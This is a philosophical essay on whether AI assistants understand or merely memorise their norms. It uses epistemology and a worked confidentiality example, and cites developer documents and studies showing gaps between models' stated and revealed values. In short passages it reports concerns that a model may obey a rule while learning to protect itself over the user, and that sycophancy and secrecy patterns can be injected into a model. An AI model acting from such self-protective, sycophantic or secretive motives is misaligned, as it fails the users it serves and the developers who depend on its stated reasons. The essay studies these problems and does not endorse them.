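# What it would mean for an AI system to understand its values and not merely memorise them

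## What it is to have a value, to memorise it and to understand it

Developers of AI assistants train them to follow norms. A norm, such as keeping confidences, is a standard for what to do in a kind of situation. The value behind a norm is whatever the norm protects or promotes, and it is the reason for the norm. Keeping confidences, for example, might protect people's freedom to speak openly to someone they trust. An assistant may reach the right verdict (the right answer or action in a single case) every time its developers check and still have learned something other than the norm they had in mind. Memorising a norm means getting verdicts right by storing cases or wording, without grasping what makes those verdicts right.

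The difference matters because an assistant in use meets far more situations than its training contained. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of the character it wants its Claude models to have, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that they hope for "not mere adherence to a set of values but genuine understanding". Philosophers have long disagreed about what understanding is.

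### How a language model comes by its norms

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how developers turn one into an assistant. In pre-training, the network learns to continue all sorts of documents, including books, news, computer code and arguments on web forums. To continue a story about two former colleagues who want the same job, it needs some model of what each of them wants and believes. So a great deal of human moral talk, and of good and bad human conduct, has shaped the network before anyone tries to give it norms. In post-training, developers feed it conversations between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the Assistant's replies come closer to what the developers prefer.

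Some companies now publish how they want their AI models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes OpenAI's Model Spec as a target for behaviour. The Spec contains hard rules that no user can override, defaults that users can change, and short sample exchanges that usually show a compliant reply beside a violation. OpenAI wrote it mainly for people to read and argue about. Anthropic wrote its constitution primarily for Claude, and gives reasons for most of the norms in the hope that the norms will generalise better to new situations.

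Developers can give a model such a document as an instruction at the start of a conversation, which affects its replies but not its parameters. To change the parameters, they have to turn the document into training data. Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* describes one way to do this. Claude models use the document to write practice conversations, draft replies that follow it and rank possible replies, and Anthropic can train later models on the results.

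*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes several methods for this training. In instruction fine-tuning, developers show the model sample replies and make that text more probable, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In preference fine-tuning, people compare whole replies, a second model learns to predict which ones they favour, and an optimiser adjusts the language model towards replies that the second model scores highly. Unlike a demonstration, a comparison also gives information about what to avoid. The newest method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, suits tasks where a program can check the answer. It seems to be of little direct use for teaching a norm like confidentiality, since no simple program can check whether a disclosure was justified.

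In all of these methods, the network receives examples of what the norm implies, which may be a model reply, a preference between two replies, or a score that Lambert calls at best a proxy for the real objective. Developers can also train on plain statements of the norm. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the sentence that an assistant named Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. But a network can memorise plain statements as well as examples.

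OpenAI says one reason its models do not yet match its Spec is that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then go wrong in situations that differ from training. Askell and colleagues worry about a subtler version of this problem. If they taught Claude always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this didn't help the person, Claude might obey the rule every time but learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to.

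### What "its values" can mean

A model's values can refer to what the model says, what it does or what it represents internally. Marks and colleagues also ask whose values they are. They attribute them to the Assistant, a character whose lines the network predicts, but are unsure how complete that account is. Anthropic concedes that even the people who shape the Assistant do not fully know who it is.

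A model's behaviour can differ from its stated principles. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) uses a distinction from economics between stated preferences, the principles a model gives in answer to general questions, and revealed preferences, the pattern of its decisions in concrete cases. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, measured both. They gave ten models a standard questionnaire on ten basic human values, such as security and benevolence, and then multiple-choice questions drawn from 3,000 requests for advice on the forum site Reddit, where each option expressed a different value. The average correlation between the questionnaire answers and the choices was 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no linear relation. It was only a little higher, at 0.41, for the 47 people in the comparison group.

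Ignorance of what the values mean does not explain the gap, since four of the models picked the right option 88.7% of the time when asked outright which one expressed a given value. The 0.32 figure is rough, because it rests on ten values and the questionnaire answers shifted more with the wording of the prompt than the choices did. Picking an option in a quiz is also a very limited form of action. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) tested something closer to conduct by having models write dialogue for 4,941 scenarios as well as state their values. The mismatch persisted even when the models reasoned explicitly about the values involved.

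A representation is a pattern of activity inside the network that stands for something, and the ones of interest here also affect the output. Marks and colleagues cite work in which researchers found patterns that were active on text where people showed sycophancy or secrecy. When the researchers injected such a pattern into the network's activity, the Assistant began to behave the same way. Evidence of this kind can help distinguish a model's stated reason, the one it gives for a verdict, from its operative reason, the one that produced the verdict. Neither the model's speech nor its conduct is enough on its own to do this. An assistant might withhold a secret and explain that the user never agreed to share it, when in fact it reacted to the word "diagnosis".

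### Knowing that and understanding why

Philosophers who study knowledge would say that a child can know from a parent that passing on a secret is wrong without understanding why. Grimm's *Understanding* (2009) gives a non-moral example. A woman's knee jostles a café table and her coffee spills. Someone who was not there learns from a reliable witness that the jostling caused the spill. That person now knows the cause, but may still be unable to say whether a harder knock would also have spilled the coffee, or whether it would have spilled with no knock at all. On Grimm's account, understanding takes mental work beyond accepting the testimony.

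The example raises a problem for testing understanding by asking for reasons. A learner can take both "this is wrong" and "because she did not consent" on trust and repeat them.

Reasons can also be false. Most philosophers hold that someone with a mistaken explanation of something does not understand why it is so. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* gives Duncan Pritchard's case of a man who blames an arsonist for a house fire that faulty wiring started. He is right that the house burned down but does not understand why. A person may still partly understand a whole subject despite having false beliefs about it. Catherine Elgin argues that a child who thinks humans descended from apes has some grasp of evolution, even though that central belief is wrong. If she is right, understanding a value could be a matter of degree.

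According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), several scholars now think that "understanding" translates the Greek *episteme* better than "knowledge" does, since Plato and Aristotle reserved the word for people who saw how things fit together or grasped their causes. Modern epistemology mostly studied knowledge of single propositions, possibly in response to scepticism or the wars of religion. Philosophers returned to understanding only at the end of the twentieth century. Elgin argued that science and art often aim at understanding and that a theory of knowledge alone cannot explain their achievements. Linda Zagzebski, who approaches the field through the intellectual virtues, found it one-sided to study knowledge and neglect understanding and wisdom. In 2003 Jonathan Kvanvig went further and argued that understanding is worth more than any of its parts,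 such as truth or justification, and that this is not true of knowledge.

Philosophers of science had their own reason for avoiding the topic of understanding. In the 1960s Carl Hempel pointed out that a poor explanation can leave people feeling that they have understood, so understanding seemed too subjective to be a standard for science. Conspiracy theories, for example, often produce this feeling. Decades later, Henk de Regt replied that the feeling of understanding is separate from understanding itself, and that a person can have either without the other. Similarly, a language model may say that it understands confidentiality, and a reader may get the same impression from a fluent paragraph it writes on the subject, but neither shows that it does.

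### The confidentiality example

A small invented example makes the problem exact. Someone asks an assistant to pass on what a user told it in confidence. Four yes-or-no features describe the case:

- **C**, consent: the user has agreed to the disclosure.
- **D**, danger: someone is in serious danger unless the information gets out.
- **M**, medical: the information concerns a medical topic.
- **F**, formal: the request has formal wording.

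Four features with two settings each give 16 cases. The right rule is to pass the information on if and only if C or D holds. Confidentiality protects the user's control over who learns what. A user who consents has exercised that control, and serious danger outweighs it. The information's topic and the wording are not reasons for or against sharing it. Some people would give medical secrets extra protection, but the example stipulates this rule so that each answer is definitely right or wrong.

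Training covers only four of the cases, none of which involves danger. In two, the topic is medical and there is no consent, and the correct verdict is to withhold the information. In the other two, the topic is not medical and there is consent, and the correct verdict is to pass the information on. Each pair has one formal and one informal request.

We can compare four learners. The first has stored a table of the training cases. The second withholds information if the topic is medical and otherwise passes it on. The third passes it on only with consent. The fourth has the right rule. Wording doesn't affect any of their verdicts, so each row below stands for two cases.

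| C | D | M | Stored table | Withhold if medical | Pass on only with consent | Right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | yes | withhold (trained) | withhold | withhold | withhold |
| yes | no | no | pass on (trained) | pass on | pass on | pass on |
| no | no | no | no entry | pass on | withhold | withhold |
| no | yes | no | no entry | pass on | withhold | pass on |
| no | yes | yes | no entry | withhold | withhold | pass on |
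| yes | no | yes | no entry | withhold | pass on | pass on |
| yes | yes | no | no entry | pass on | pass on | pass on |
| yes | yes | yes | no entry | withhold | pass on | pass on |

All four get every training case right. Over the full sixteen cases, the medical rule is right in 8, the consent rule in 12 and the right rule in 16. The stored table is right in its own 4, and its score on the other twelve depends on what it does when it finds no entry. If it passes the information on by default, it scores 14, because that is the right action in ten of those twelve. It would then beat the consent rule without any understanding of consent, so a high score on the full set is also weak evidence of understanding.

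The training set has two gaps. First, every case has either consent or a medical topic, never both, so no case shows which of them matters. The medical topic is a surface feature, meaning a property that went along with the right verdict in training but is not a reason for it. Second, danger never occurs, so training gives no evidence about whether it matters. Ten thousand more conversations of the same two kinds would fill neither gap. One new case with consent, a medical topic and no danger would show that the medical rule is wrong, but the consent rule would still give the right verdict. Only a case with danger and without consent would show that the consent rule is wrong too.

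These four rules are not the only candidates. There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways of assigning "withhold" or "pass on" to sixteen cases, and 2¹² = 4,096 of them agree with the training set. Saul Kripke based a sceptical puzzle about meaning on the fact that a finite set of cases fits many rules. Most of the 4,096 are bizarre, and a real network is not equally likely to learn each of them. Before post-training, it has also been trained on a great deal of text about secrets, consent and danger, and it is trained on far more than four cases. The example shows the kind of gap that can exist between succeeding in training and learning the right rule, but experiments are needed to measure that gap in actual models.

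The training record alone does not distinguish the four learners. Philosophers disagree about what more the last one would need to count as understanding confidentiality. Some think it must be able to say how the verdict would change if the user had agreed, or if nobody were in danger. Others think it needs an internal model of what the verdict depends on. A third group thinks that reliably telling right from wrong is enough. A fourth thinks that a learner indifferent to the user's trust has not understood the value at all, however good its verdicts.

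## The view that understanding is the ability to answer what-if questions

A car mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never worked on, and can tell which changes would stop it running and which would make no difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to illustrate the view, shared by Elgin, de Regt and Daniel Wilkenfeld, that someone who grasps how things fit together can do things that others cannot, such as draw new inferences and handle new cases. For a norm, the central ability is counterfactual competence, the ability to say correctly how a verdict would change if the facts were different. Grimm's *Understanding as an Epistemic Goal* (2005) similarly describes grasping as the ability to anticipate how a change in one thing will change another that depends on it.

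This view has several strengths. It explains what is missing in the person who only heard about the spilled coffee. It deals with Hempel's worry about subjectivity, since other people can check whether someone has an ability. Abilities come in degrees, as understanding seems to. A developer who wants an AI system to follow a norm in situations it wasn't trained for wants something very like the mechanic's skill with unfamiliar engines.

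### Woodward's what-if questions

The idea draws heavily on a theory of explanation. In *Explanation*, the philosopher James Woodward discusses Wesley Salmon's example of John Jones, a man who regularly takes birth control pills. No man who takes them gets pregnant. This regularity has no exceptions and correctly predicts that Jones will not get pregnant, but the pills are not the reason, because he would not have got pregnant if he had stopped taking them. The learner that withholds information whenever the topic is medical has a similar problem, and its regularity also had no exceptions in training.

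Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, propose that explanations work by answering "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". Suppose a plant's height Y depends on the water X₁ and the fertiliser X₂ that it gets:

Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U

Here a₁ and a₂ are fixed numbers and U stands for unknown sources of error. If someone had changed the water by ΔX₁ and the fertiliser by ΔX₂, the formula implies that the height would have changed by a₁ΔX₁ + a₂ΔX₂. If this is roughly true for some changes, the formula explains the plant's height, even though it is nothing like a law of nature and may fail for other plants. It must correctly predict how the height would differ under some changes, so a formula that gave the same height whatever anyone did to the plant would explain nothing, however accurate it was.

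The change also has to affect the outcome only through the factor being tested. If someone waters the plant with a high-pressure hose and damages it, the result is weak evidence about the effect of water. Testing a norm by editing cases raises the same difficulty. Rewriting a request so that the user has consented might also make it sound friendlier, and then it is unclear whether the consent or the tone changed the verdict.

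Hitchcock and Woodward call an explanation deeper if it holds under a wider range of changes. Galileo's law of falling bodies works near the ground, but it treats the planet's mass and radius as fixed, so it fails on Mars and for falls from heights that are large compared with the earth's radius. Newton's laws include both as variables. The consent rule resembles Galileo's law because it leaves out danger. It is right in all eight cases without danger and goes wrong only when danger matters. So it seems fair to credit the third learner with a shallow understanding of confidentiality, and the second with none.

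Woodward's theory is about causes, and a lack of consent makes a disclosure wrong without causing it to be wrong in the way that water causes growth. This is probably not a serious obstacle, because what-if questions about a norm only need to have right answers. *General Interventionist Theory* extends Woodward's approach to non-causal explanations, especially mathematical ones, and Grimm, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is willing to count the dependence of evaluative facts on other facts.

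### Hills's six abilities

Alison Hills has worked out the view for morality in the most detail. Hills (2015), in *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement*, gives a list of six abilities that goes back to her *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Take the claim that it was wrong to pass on what a user said, and suppose the reason is that the user had not agreed and nobody was in danger. Someone who understands why it was wrong accepts the claim, is right about the reason, and can, at least to some extent:

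1. follow another person's explanation of why it was wrong
2. explain in their own words why it was wrong
3. conclude that it was wrong when given the reason
4. reach the right conclusion in a similar case from the reason that applies there
5. give the reason when told that it was wrong
6. give the right reason in a similar case when told the verdict there.

A learner could show most of these abilities by storing one good paragraph about one case. Asking for an explanation in the learner's own words should rule out recitation in people, but a language model can rephrase almost any sentence. The fourth and sixth abilities are harder to fake because they require the learner to handle cases it hasn't been told about. Hills requires these cases to be similar to the original but not identical, and doesn't specify how similar.

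A person can have some of these abilities without the others. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, quotes Karen Jones's description of Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but bad at spotting it. Peter recognises blatant cases. When women explain why a subtler remark is sexist, he can sometimes see it, but he cannot then recognise the next subtle case by himself. He has some of the first ability and little of the fourth. An examiner who only checked whether Peter could follow explanations would overestimate his understanding.

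### Wilkenfeld's manipulable representations

Hills's list is about explaining and concluding. Wilkenfeld (2013), in *Understanding as representation manipulability*, gives a more general account, meant to cover theories, events, people and works of art. On this account, to understand something is to have a mental representation of it that one could manipulate in useful ways. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this includes correcting small mistakes in the representation and using it to assess similar cases. What counts as useful depends on the context, so a student may understand a war well enough for an introductory history class but not for a panel of historians. J. Adam Carter objects that it would be more natural to say that the student understands the war to a lesser degree in front of the panel. Degrees seem better for describing the understanding of a norm, because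 they let a tester compare two learners without first deciding who is asking.

Christoph Kelp raises a more basic objection. He imagines a being that knows everything but draws no inferences and makes no predictions. Such a being would surely understand everything, he argues, so understanding does not require manipulating anything. But Wilkenfeld requires only that one *could* manipulate the representation, and an idle being might have abilities it never uses. Someone who already thinks that knowing facts is not enough can also deny that the being understands. Still, the objection brings out the assumption that an ability has to rest on something in the learner. Finnur Dellsén thinks that understanding consists in this underlying model.

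### Why testimony passes on knowledge more easily

Hills uses the abilities to explain why it seems odd to take moral claims on trust. Suppose a seriously ill friend asks you to help end her life. You don't know what to do, so you ask your parish priest, whose judgement you rightly respect. He tells you that helping her is acceptable but gives no reasons. Hills calls this pure moral testimony. She thinks that if you trust him and he is right, you know what to do. But only he has responded to the reasons, because you don't know what they are. You could not say whether the answer would be the same if your friend were likely to recover.

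Knowledge passes easily from one person to another because the listener only has to accept a sentence. Hills argues that understanding is more like knowing how to swim, and people usually need practice to acquire such abilities. She allows that moral education has to begin with claims taken on trust.

Not everyone agrees that understanding is so hard to pass on. If I ask why you are late and you say "traffic", I seem to understand. *Stanford*'s survey takes this example from Grimm, who says testimony can pass on understanding when the listener already has the right concepts, and *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* defends a similar conclusion about moral testimony. But in the traffic example, I already know how traffic slows people down and that leaving earlier would have helped, so you supply only the one fact I lack. Hills could accept this, since she says only that testimony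 *usually* fails to give understanding. The disagreement is then about how much relevant background the listener already has, and a pre-trained language model might have a great deal.

Others doubt that abilities separate understanding from knowledge. Sliwa, in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, holds that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong. Emily Sullivan points out that even knowing that a traffic light is red takes an ability, since I would have to get the colour right if it were green. That is true, but it is an ability to keep track of a single fact. Someone who relies on the priest can do that too, by asking him again whenever the situation changes, but they cannot work out the new answer when he is away.

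### Changing one feature at a time

The confidentiality example lets us turn this view into a test. A change to one feature of a case is relevant if it should change the verdict, and irrelevant otherwise. For a first test, we can also define Hills's "similar" cases precisely as cases that differ in one feature.

Each of the 16 cases has four neighbours of this kind. Every change links two cases, so there are 16 × 4 / 2 = 32 changes. Adding or removing consent alters the right verdict only when there is no danger, which gives four changes, one for each combination of topic and wording. Adding or removing danger alters it only when there is no consent, which gives another four. The remaining 24 changes leave the right verdict as it is. A learner gets a change right if its verdict shifts exactly when the right verdict does.

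| Learner | Right verdicts (of 16) | Relevant changes (of 8) | Irrelevant changes (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold if medical | 8 | 0 | 16 |
| Always pass on | 12 | 0 | 24 |
| Pass on only with consent | 12 | 4 | 20 |
| Stored table, otherwise pass on | 14 | 4 | 22 |
| Right rule | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Reverse of the right rule | 0 | 8 | 24 |

The medical rule scores 0 out of 8 on relevant changes, so it responds to nothing that matters, yet its half marks for verdicts make it look partly right about confidentiality. The consent rule and a learner that passes on everything to everyone also tie on verdicts, at 12 each. Adding the two kinds of change together would not separate them, because both would get 24 out of 32. They differ only when a tester scores relevant changes separately, which gives the consent rule half marks and the indiscriminate learner none.

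The stored table is a harder case, because it does at least as well as the consent rule in every column. The two differ in which changes they get right. The consent rule gets all four relevant changes of consent right and none of the relevant changes of danger, as a learner with one correct idea would. The table gets two of each right, because its verdicts respond to consent and danger only when the topic is medical, and nothing about confidentiality could justify that pattern.

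The bottom row shows why testers need to count verdicts as well as changes. A learner that did the opposite of the right thing every time would get every change right. Single changes connect all 16 cases, so a learner that gets all 32 changes and any one verdict right must get every verdict right. The changes plus one verdict therefore contain the same information as a full set of verdicts. Counting changes is still useful in practice because few real tests cover every case, and the changes show a tester which cases to compare. The four training cases contained only two of the 32 changes, both in wording.

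Changing one fact at a time can also miss facts that matter. When the user has consented and someone is also in danger, removing either fact leaves the verdict the same. A tester who tried only single changes from that starting point would wrongly conclude that neither consent nor danger mattered. The tester has to remove both to see their effect. Researchers have run what-if tests on real models, but each case is a passage of prose, which makes it much harder to change one thing at a time.

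### Changed facts and changed values

These changes all alter the facts and keep the values fixed. A what-if question can also alter the values. If privacy did not matter, there would be no reason to withhold anything in the example, so the verdict would switch in the four cases with neither consent nor danger. If privacy mattered so much that even serious danger could not outweigh it, the right rule would be the consent rule. A learner that follows the consent rule therefore gives the same verdicts whether it has failed to notice danger or has noticed it and given it no weight.

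What-if questions about facts and what-if questions about values are easy to confuse. "What if nobody minded having their secrets passed on?" is about facts, since it concerns what people want. "What if it did not matter whether they minded?" is about values. In Hitchcock and Woodward's terms, the first changes an input to the formula and the second changes the formula itself.

Answering the second kind well is some evidence that a learner connects the norm with its reason, which a list of verdicts does not. But it is poor evidence about the learner's own values, since a historian can work out what a duelling code required without accepting any of it. *The Object of Moral Understanding* (2024) argues that a person can understand why something is so and still fail to see how it bears on what to do. An assistant could also make the opposite mistake and treat a hypothetical value as one it should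 act on. If asked to suppose that privacy did not matter, it should be able to say what would follow and still keep the user's secret.

### The lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a typed conversation. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation of a certain length. Whenever someone types a line, the machine finds a listed conversation that matches the conversation so far and prints the next line. Block argued that the machine would have no intelligence, even though its replies would be as good as an intelligent person's, because intelligence depends partly on how something produces its answers.

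The same objection applies to any finite test of understanding. A table of 16 verdicts is enough to get all 32 changes right. A table that also stores an explanation with each verdict will do well on Hills's list for those cases. If "does privacy matter?" becomes a fifth feature, a table of 32 entries can handle that question too.

Hitchcock and Woodward come close to this problem when they alter Galileo's law so that it gives correct results for a few chosen heights and wrong ones in between. They say the altered law explains nothing, and compare it to a broken watch that is right twice a day. They therefore require that a generalisation hold for all small changes around the actual case. This rules out a table with gaps, but a complete table would meet the requirement.

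One reply is that a complete table would be impossibly large. Each yes-or-no feature added to the description of a situation doubles the number of entries. Thirty features need about a billion entries, and three hundred need about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Descriptions of real situations vary in more than three hundred ways.

The objection that such a machine could not be built does not answer Block, who anticipated it. His claim was about what intelligence is, so the machine only had to be conceivable. If the imaginary table gives all the right answers without understanding, then understanding is not the same as giving the right answers. A defender of the ability view can say that real abilities must extend to questions nobody prepared for, but that is already a condition on how the learner gets its answers.

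The reply is much stronger as a claim about evidence. Suppose a learner has stored one in a hundred of the possible cases and tosses a coin for the rest. Its chance of getting 100 randomly chosen cases right is about 2 in 10³⁰, so a real system that passed such a test would almost certainly be using some pattern in the cases. This inference requires that the questions be new to the learner and that there be enough features to make the possible cases too many to store. A table for thirty features has fewer entries than a large language model has parameters.

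But the pattern could still be the wrong one. "Withhold if medical" takes up less room than the right rule, so an argument from size can't rule it out. Only well-chosen questions can, and a tester who forgot to ask about danger would give the consent rule full marks. A learner could also do something between storing a complete table and learning a rule, by storing some cases and treating each new one like the stored case that shares the most features with it. In the confidentiality example, this method produces a tie in 8 of the 16 cases, because they are as close to the withheld requests as to the ones passed on. To break the tie, the learner would have to decide whether consent or the topic counts for more, which the training cases don't settle.

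## The view that understanding is a model of what depends on what

Block's imaginary machine has a reply for every line of conversation but nothing that represents why one reply is better than another. Several philosophers think that understanding consists in having such a representation. On their view, the mechanic can tell what would stop an unfamiliar engine because she has a model of how its parts depend on one another. Her correct answers to what-if questions are evidence that she has this model.

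### Causation and grounding

One thing depends on another when it is so because of the other. The most familiar kind of dependence is causation, as when a knee jostles a table and the coffee spills. Other kinds involve no physical influence. Socrates' death made his wife Xanthippe a widow without anything having to travel from his cell to her. Grimm, in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, takes this example from Jaegwon Kim, who treats causation as one kind of dependence among several. The properties of a whole depend on the properties of its parts, and evaluative facts depend on other facts. St Francis, for example, was good because he was benevolent, though it would be odd to say that his benevolence caused his goodness.

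Many philosophers call this last relation grounding. One fact grounds another if the second holds in virtue of the first. For example, a disclosure may be wrong partly because it was made without consent.

Greco (2018), in *Education and the Transmission of Understanding*, traces the idea to Aristotle, whose four "causes" were ways one thing can depend on another. A house may have burned down because of an explosion, because it was made of wood, or because its owner wanted the insurance money. Greco adds logical, mathematical and conceptual dependence, and pictures these relations as a net. People understand something when they know where it sits in the net. They understand it more deeply if they know the more fundamental relations, and more broadly if they know more kinds of relation.

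A model of dependence includes the direction of dependence, which even a perfect correlation does not reveal. Lynch's *Understanding and Coming to Understand* shows this with a question from Plato's *Euthyphro*. Suppose that in every possible world the gods love all holy things and nothing else. Someone could know this and still not know whether the gods love things because they are holy, or whether things are holy because the gods love them. Ordinary what-if questions would not help, since being holy and being loved by the gods go together however we change the facts.

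### Dellsén's account

In *Beyond Explanation*, Dellsén uses these relations to define understanding. A dependency model represents what a phenomenon does and does not depend on. Someone understands a phenomenon if and only if they grasp a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive dependency model of it, or of the parts that matter in the context. Their degree of understanding is proportional to the model's accuracy and comprehensiveness.

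In *Understanding and Transparency*, Grimm draws a map of this kind for the spilled coffee. It has points for the knee, the time of day, the music in the café and the colour of the cup, but only the knee has an arrow leading to the spill. Adding an arrow from the music would make the map less accurate, while leaving the music out would make it less comprehensive, though this hardly matters unless there was some reason to suspect the music. As Dellsén points out, we almost never understand an American election better for knowing that it didn't depend on the number of grains of sand on an island in the Maldives.

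Accuracy and comprehensiveness can conflict. A scientist may cover more factors by describing them roughly, or leave some out to describe the rest exactly, and either choice can improve understanding if the gain in one outweighs the loss in the other. When people say that someone understands something, without saying how well, Dellsén takes them to mean that the person's understanding passes a threshold, which varies with context.

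Unlike many philosophers, Dellsén holds that understanding a thing does not require an explanation of it, because some discoveries improve a dependency model without explaining its subject. For example, the sun and the moon look almost the same size in the sky, and generations of astronomers suspected a connection, but the match is a coincidence. The sun is about 400 times as wide as the moon and about 400 times as far away. Dellsén also discusses an electron that has an equal chance of going left or right. Nothing explains why it went left rather than right, and someone who knows this understands the system better than someone who is still looking for the cause.

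Kareem Khalifa, who thinks understanding does require an explanation, replies that a discovery of independence only rules out some possible explanations. Khalifa calls the result "proto-understanding". Knowing what a norm doesn't depend on is still very useful to anyone learning it. In the confidentiality example, 4,096 rules fit the training cases, but only four would remain for a learner that also knew that the topic and the wording do not matter.

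The account is vaguer about what it means to grasp a model. Dellsén uses "grasp" as a placeholder and stays neutral on whether human minds contain models at all. This makes it hard to say what is wrong with a lookup table. Someone could work out from a full table of sixteen verdicts that consent matters and wording does not, so perhaps the table is itself a dependency model. One could follow Grimm and add that a person must be able to use the map to anticipate changes, but this brings back the abilities that Hills and Woodward describe. The dependency view still adds a claim about what produces the answers, which researchers can check by looking inside a network.

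### From phenomena to norms

Dellsén's examples come from natural science, so a dependency model of a norm needs some relation to take the place of causation. In *The Object of Moral Understanding*, Samuel Dishaw suggests one such relation, the support that a consideration gives to an action. Most writers on the subject, including Hills, assume that moral understanding means understanding why some moral claim is true. Dishaw accepts that this is part of it, but argues that understanding such support is another central part.

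Dishaw imagines a hedge fund manager who plans to buy the rights to a medicine and raise its price. The manager can explain why this would be wrong, but does not treat its wrongness as a reason against doing it. One could say that the manager understands but does not care. Dishaw replies that a weak-willed manager would conclude "I shouldn't do this" before doing it, but this one never reaches that conclusion.

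Anna, a journalist, has the opposite problem. Before a dangerous assignment, she weighs how much the truth would worry her parents against the dishonesty of hiding it, and decides to lie. Suppose this is the wrong decision. Anna can't understand why lying is right, because it isn't, and she doesn't understand why telling the truth is right, because she doesn't believe it is. Yet she has noticed what matters and which way each consideration counts, so Dishaw credits her with partial understanding. A test that counted only verdicts would wrongly give no credit to her, or to an AI system that weighed the right considerations but reached the wrong verdict because it slightly misjudged their weights.

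The confidentiality norm has a simple dependency model. The verdict depends on consent and on danger, both of which favour passing the information on, and it does not depend on the topic or the wording. The direction of support matters here. These are the four rules that remain once the learner has ruled out topic and wording:

- pass on only with consent
- pass on with consent or danger
- pass on with consent, unless there is danger
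- pass on if there is consent or danger, but not both.

The last two rules require withholding the information when the user has agreed and someone is in danger. A learner that knew danger favours disclosure would reject both. That leaves the consent rule and the right rule, which differ only in whether serious danger outweighs a lack of consent.

These relations depend in turn on people's interests. Consent matters because confidentiality protects people's interests in controlling who learns about them and in speaking openly, and danger matters because it also threatens people's interests, often more serious ones. A learner that knows this can compare consent and danger by their effects on people.

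The second layer does not change any of the sixteen verdicts, but it matters in cases with features that the example leaves out. A learner might follow the right rule but think consent matters only because users who have agreed do not complain. If someone asks it for the secrets of a user who will never find out, it sees no reason to keep quiet. A learner that knows why confidentiality matters would see a reason, and Greco would say that its understanding is deeper.

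The layers of explanation presumably end somewhere. Dishaw considers a man, Konstantin, who wants to marry because his life would then be happy and meaningful. There may be no further explanation of why that is a reason to marry. If so, a good dependency model would include that fact, just as a good model of the electron includes the fact that nothing makes it go left.

### When a feature counts both ways

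Each consideration so far has either always counted for something or always counted against it, but Jonathan Dancy thinks that a reason for something in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* sets out this view, called holism about reasons. If something looks red to me, I normally have a reason to believe it is red. But if I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue. The fact that an act is illegal usually counts against it, but it can count in favour if the act is a protest against the law.

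In the confidentiality example, "danger" means that someone is in serious danger *unless the information gets out*, which avoids this problem. Danger alone can be a reason either to share information or to withhold it. If a woman is hiding from a violent former partner, the danger to her is a reason not to pass on her address.

Dancy explains such variation by separating reasons from the conditions that let them be reasons. If I promised to do something, that is a reason to do it. The fact that nobody forced me to promise is an enabling condition rather than a second reason, because without it the promise would give me no reason. A disabling condition takes a reason away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny joke. Its being funny is normally a reason to tell it, but may be no reason at all if the joke is also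 offensive. Other conditions make a reason stronger or weaker. For example, a joke may be more worth telling if the mood is too gloomy.

These distinctions separate consent from danger, even though the two have the same effect on the verdicts. Swapping C and D in the rule "pass on if and only if C or D holds" would not change the rule. The user's claim to control who learns the secret is a reason to keep quiet. Consent removes that reason, while danger only outweighs it, and an outweighed reason can still affect how someone should act. For example, an assistant that reveals a secret to save a life should still reveal no more than necessary. A learner that scored 16 out of 16 but treated danger as a kind of consent might publish the whole conversation.

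A dependency model can include enabling and disabling conditions if its arrows can also depend on things. In the confidentiality model, an arrow could run from "nobody put pressure on the user" to the arrow that connects consent with the verdict. Dellsén's definition does not rule this out. Generalists, who think morality is best understood in terms of principles, make a similar reply to Dancy. They argue that even if a reason varies with its context, principles may be able to capture how it varies.

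An endless list of conditions would be more damaging to this view. Users may agree to share a secret under pressure, as a joke, or without realising who will hear it. Dancy compares an experienced moral judge to someone who knows the word "and", which has many uses but, he thinks, no shared core meaning. If morality is like this, no finite dependency model of confidentiality could be complete. But Dellsén's account doesn't require completeness. Most events have causes going back to the beginning of the universe, and people still understand some of those events.

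An endless list would also make the second layer more valuable. A learner that knows consent matters as a way of exercising control can work out that joking consent does not count, even if it has never met a case. Dancy might reply that no single purpose accounts for every such condition. He may be right, but as the generalists Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue, if people can reliably judge new cases, there must be some pattern to find. The same seems true of a network with a finite number of parameters, though the pattern it finds may be too complicated for anyone to state.

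### What the model has to be accurate to

To be accurate, a model has to match something. In the spilled coffee example, it has to match what happened in the café. For an AI system's norms, there are at least three candidates: the developer's document, the norms of a community, and the moral truth.

Dellsén distinguishes between understanding a phenomenon and understanding a theory about it. Someone could understand the abandoned phlogiston theory of heat perfectly and still have only a limited understanding of heat. Similarly, an assistant could have a perfect dependency model of its developer's document but understand confidentiality poorly if the document is wrong about it.

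For some norms the document is the right standard, because without it there would be no norm. If a developer wants an assistant to answer in German, the developer's decision may be the only reason it should. Similarly, an act is illegal partly because of what the person did and partly because a law forbids it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gideon Rosen and David Enoch think that moral principles also help make particular acts wrong, whereas Selim Berker thinks that other facts, such as what the person did, are enough. But even on Rosen and Enoch's view, a company does not create a moral principle by writing it down.

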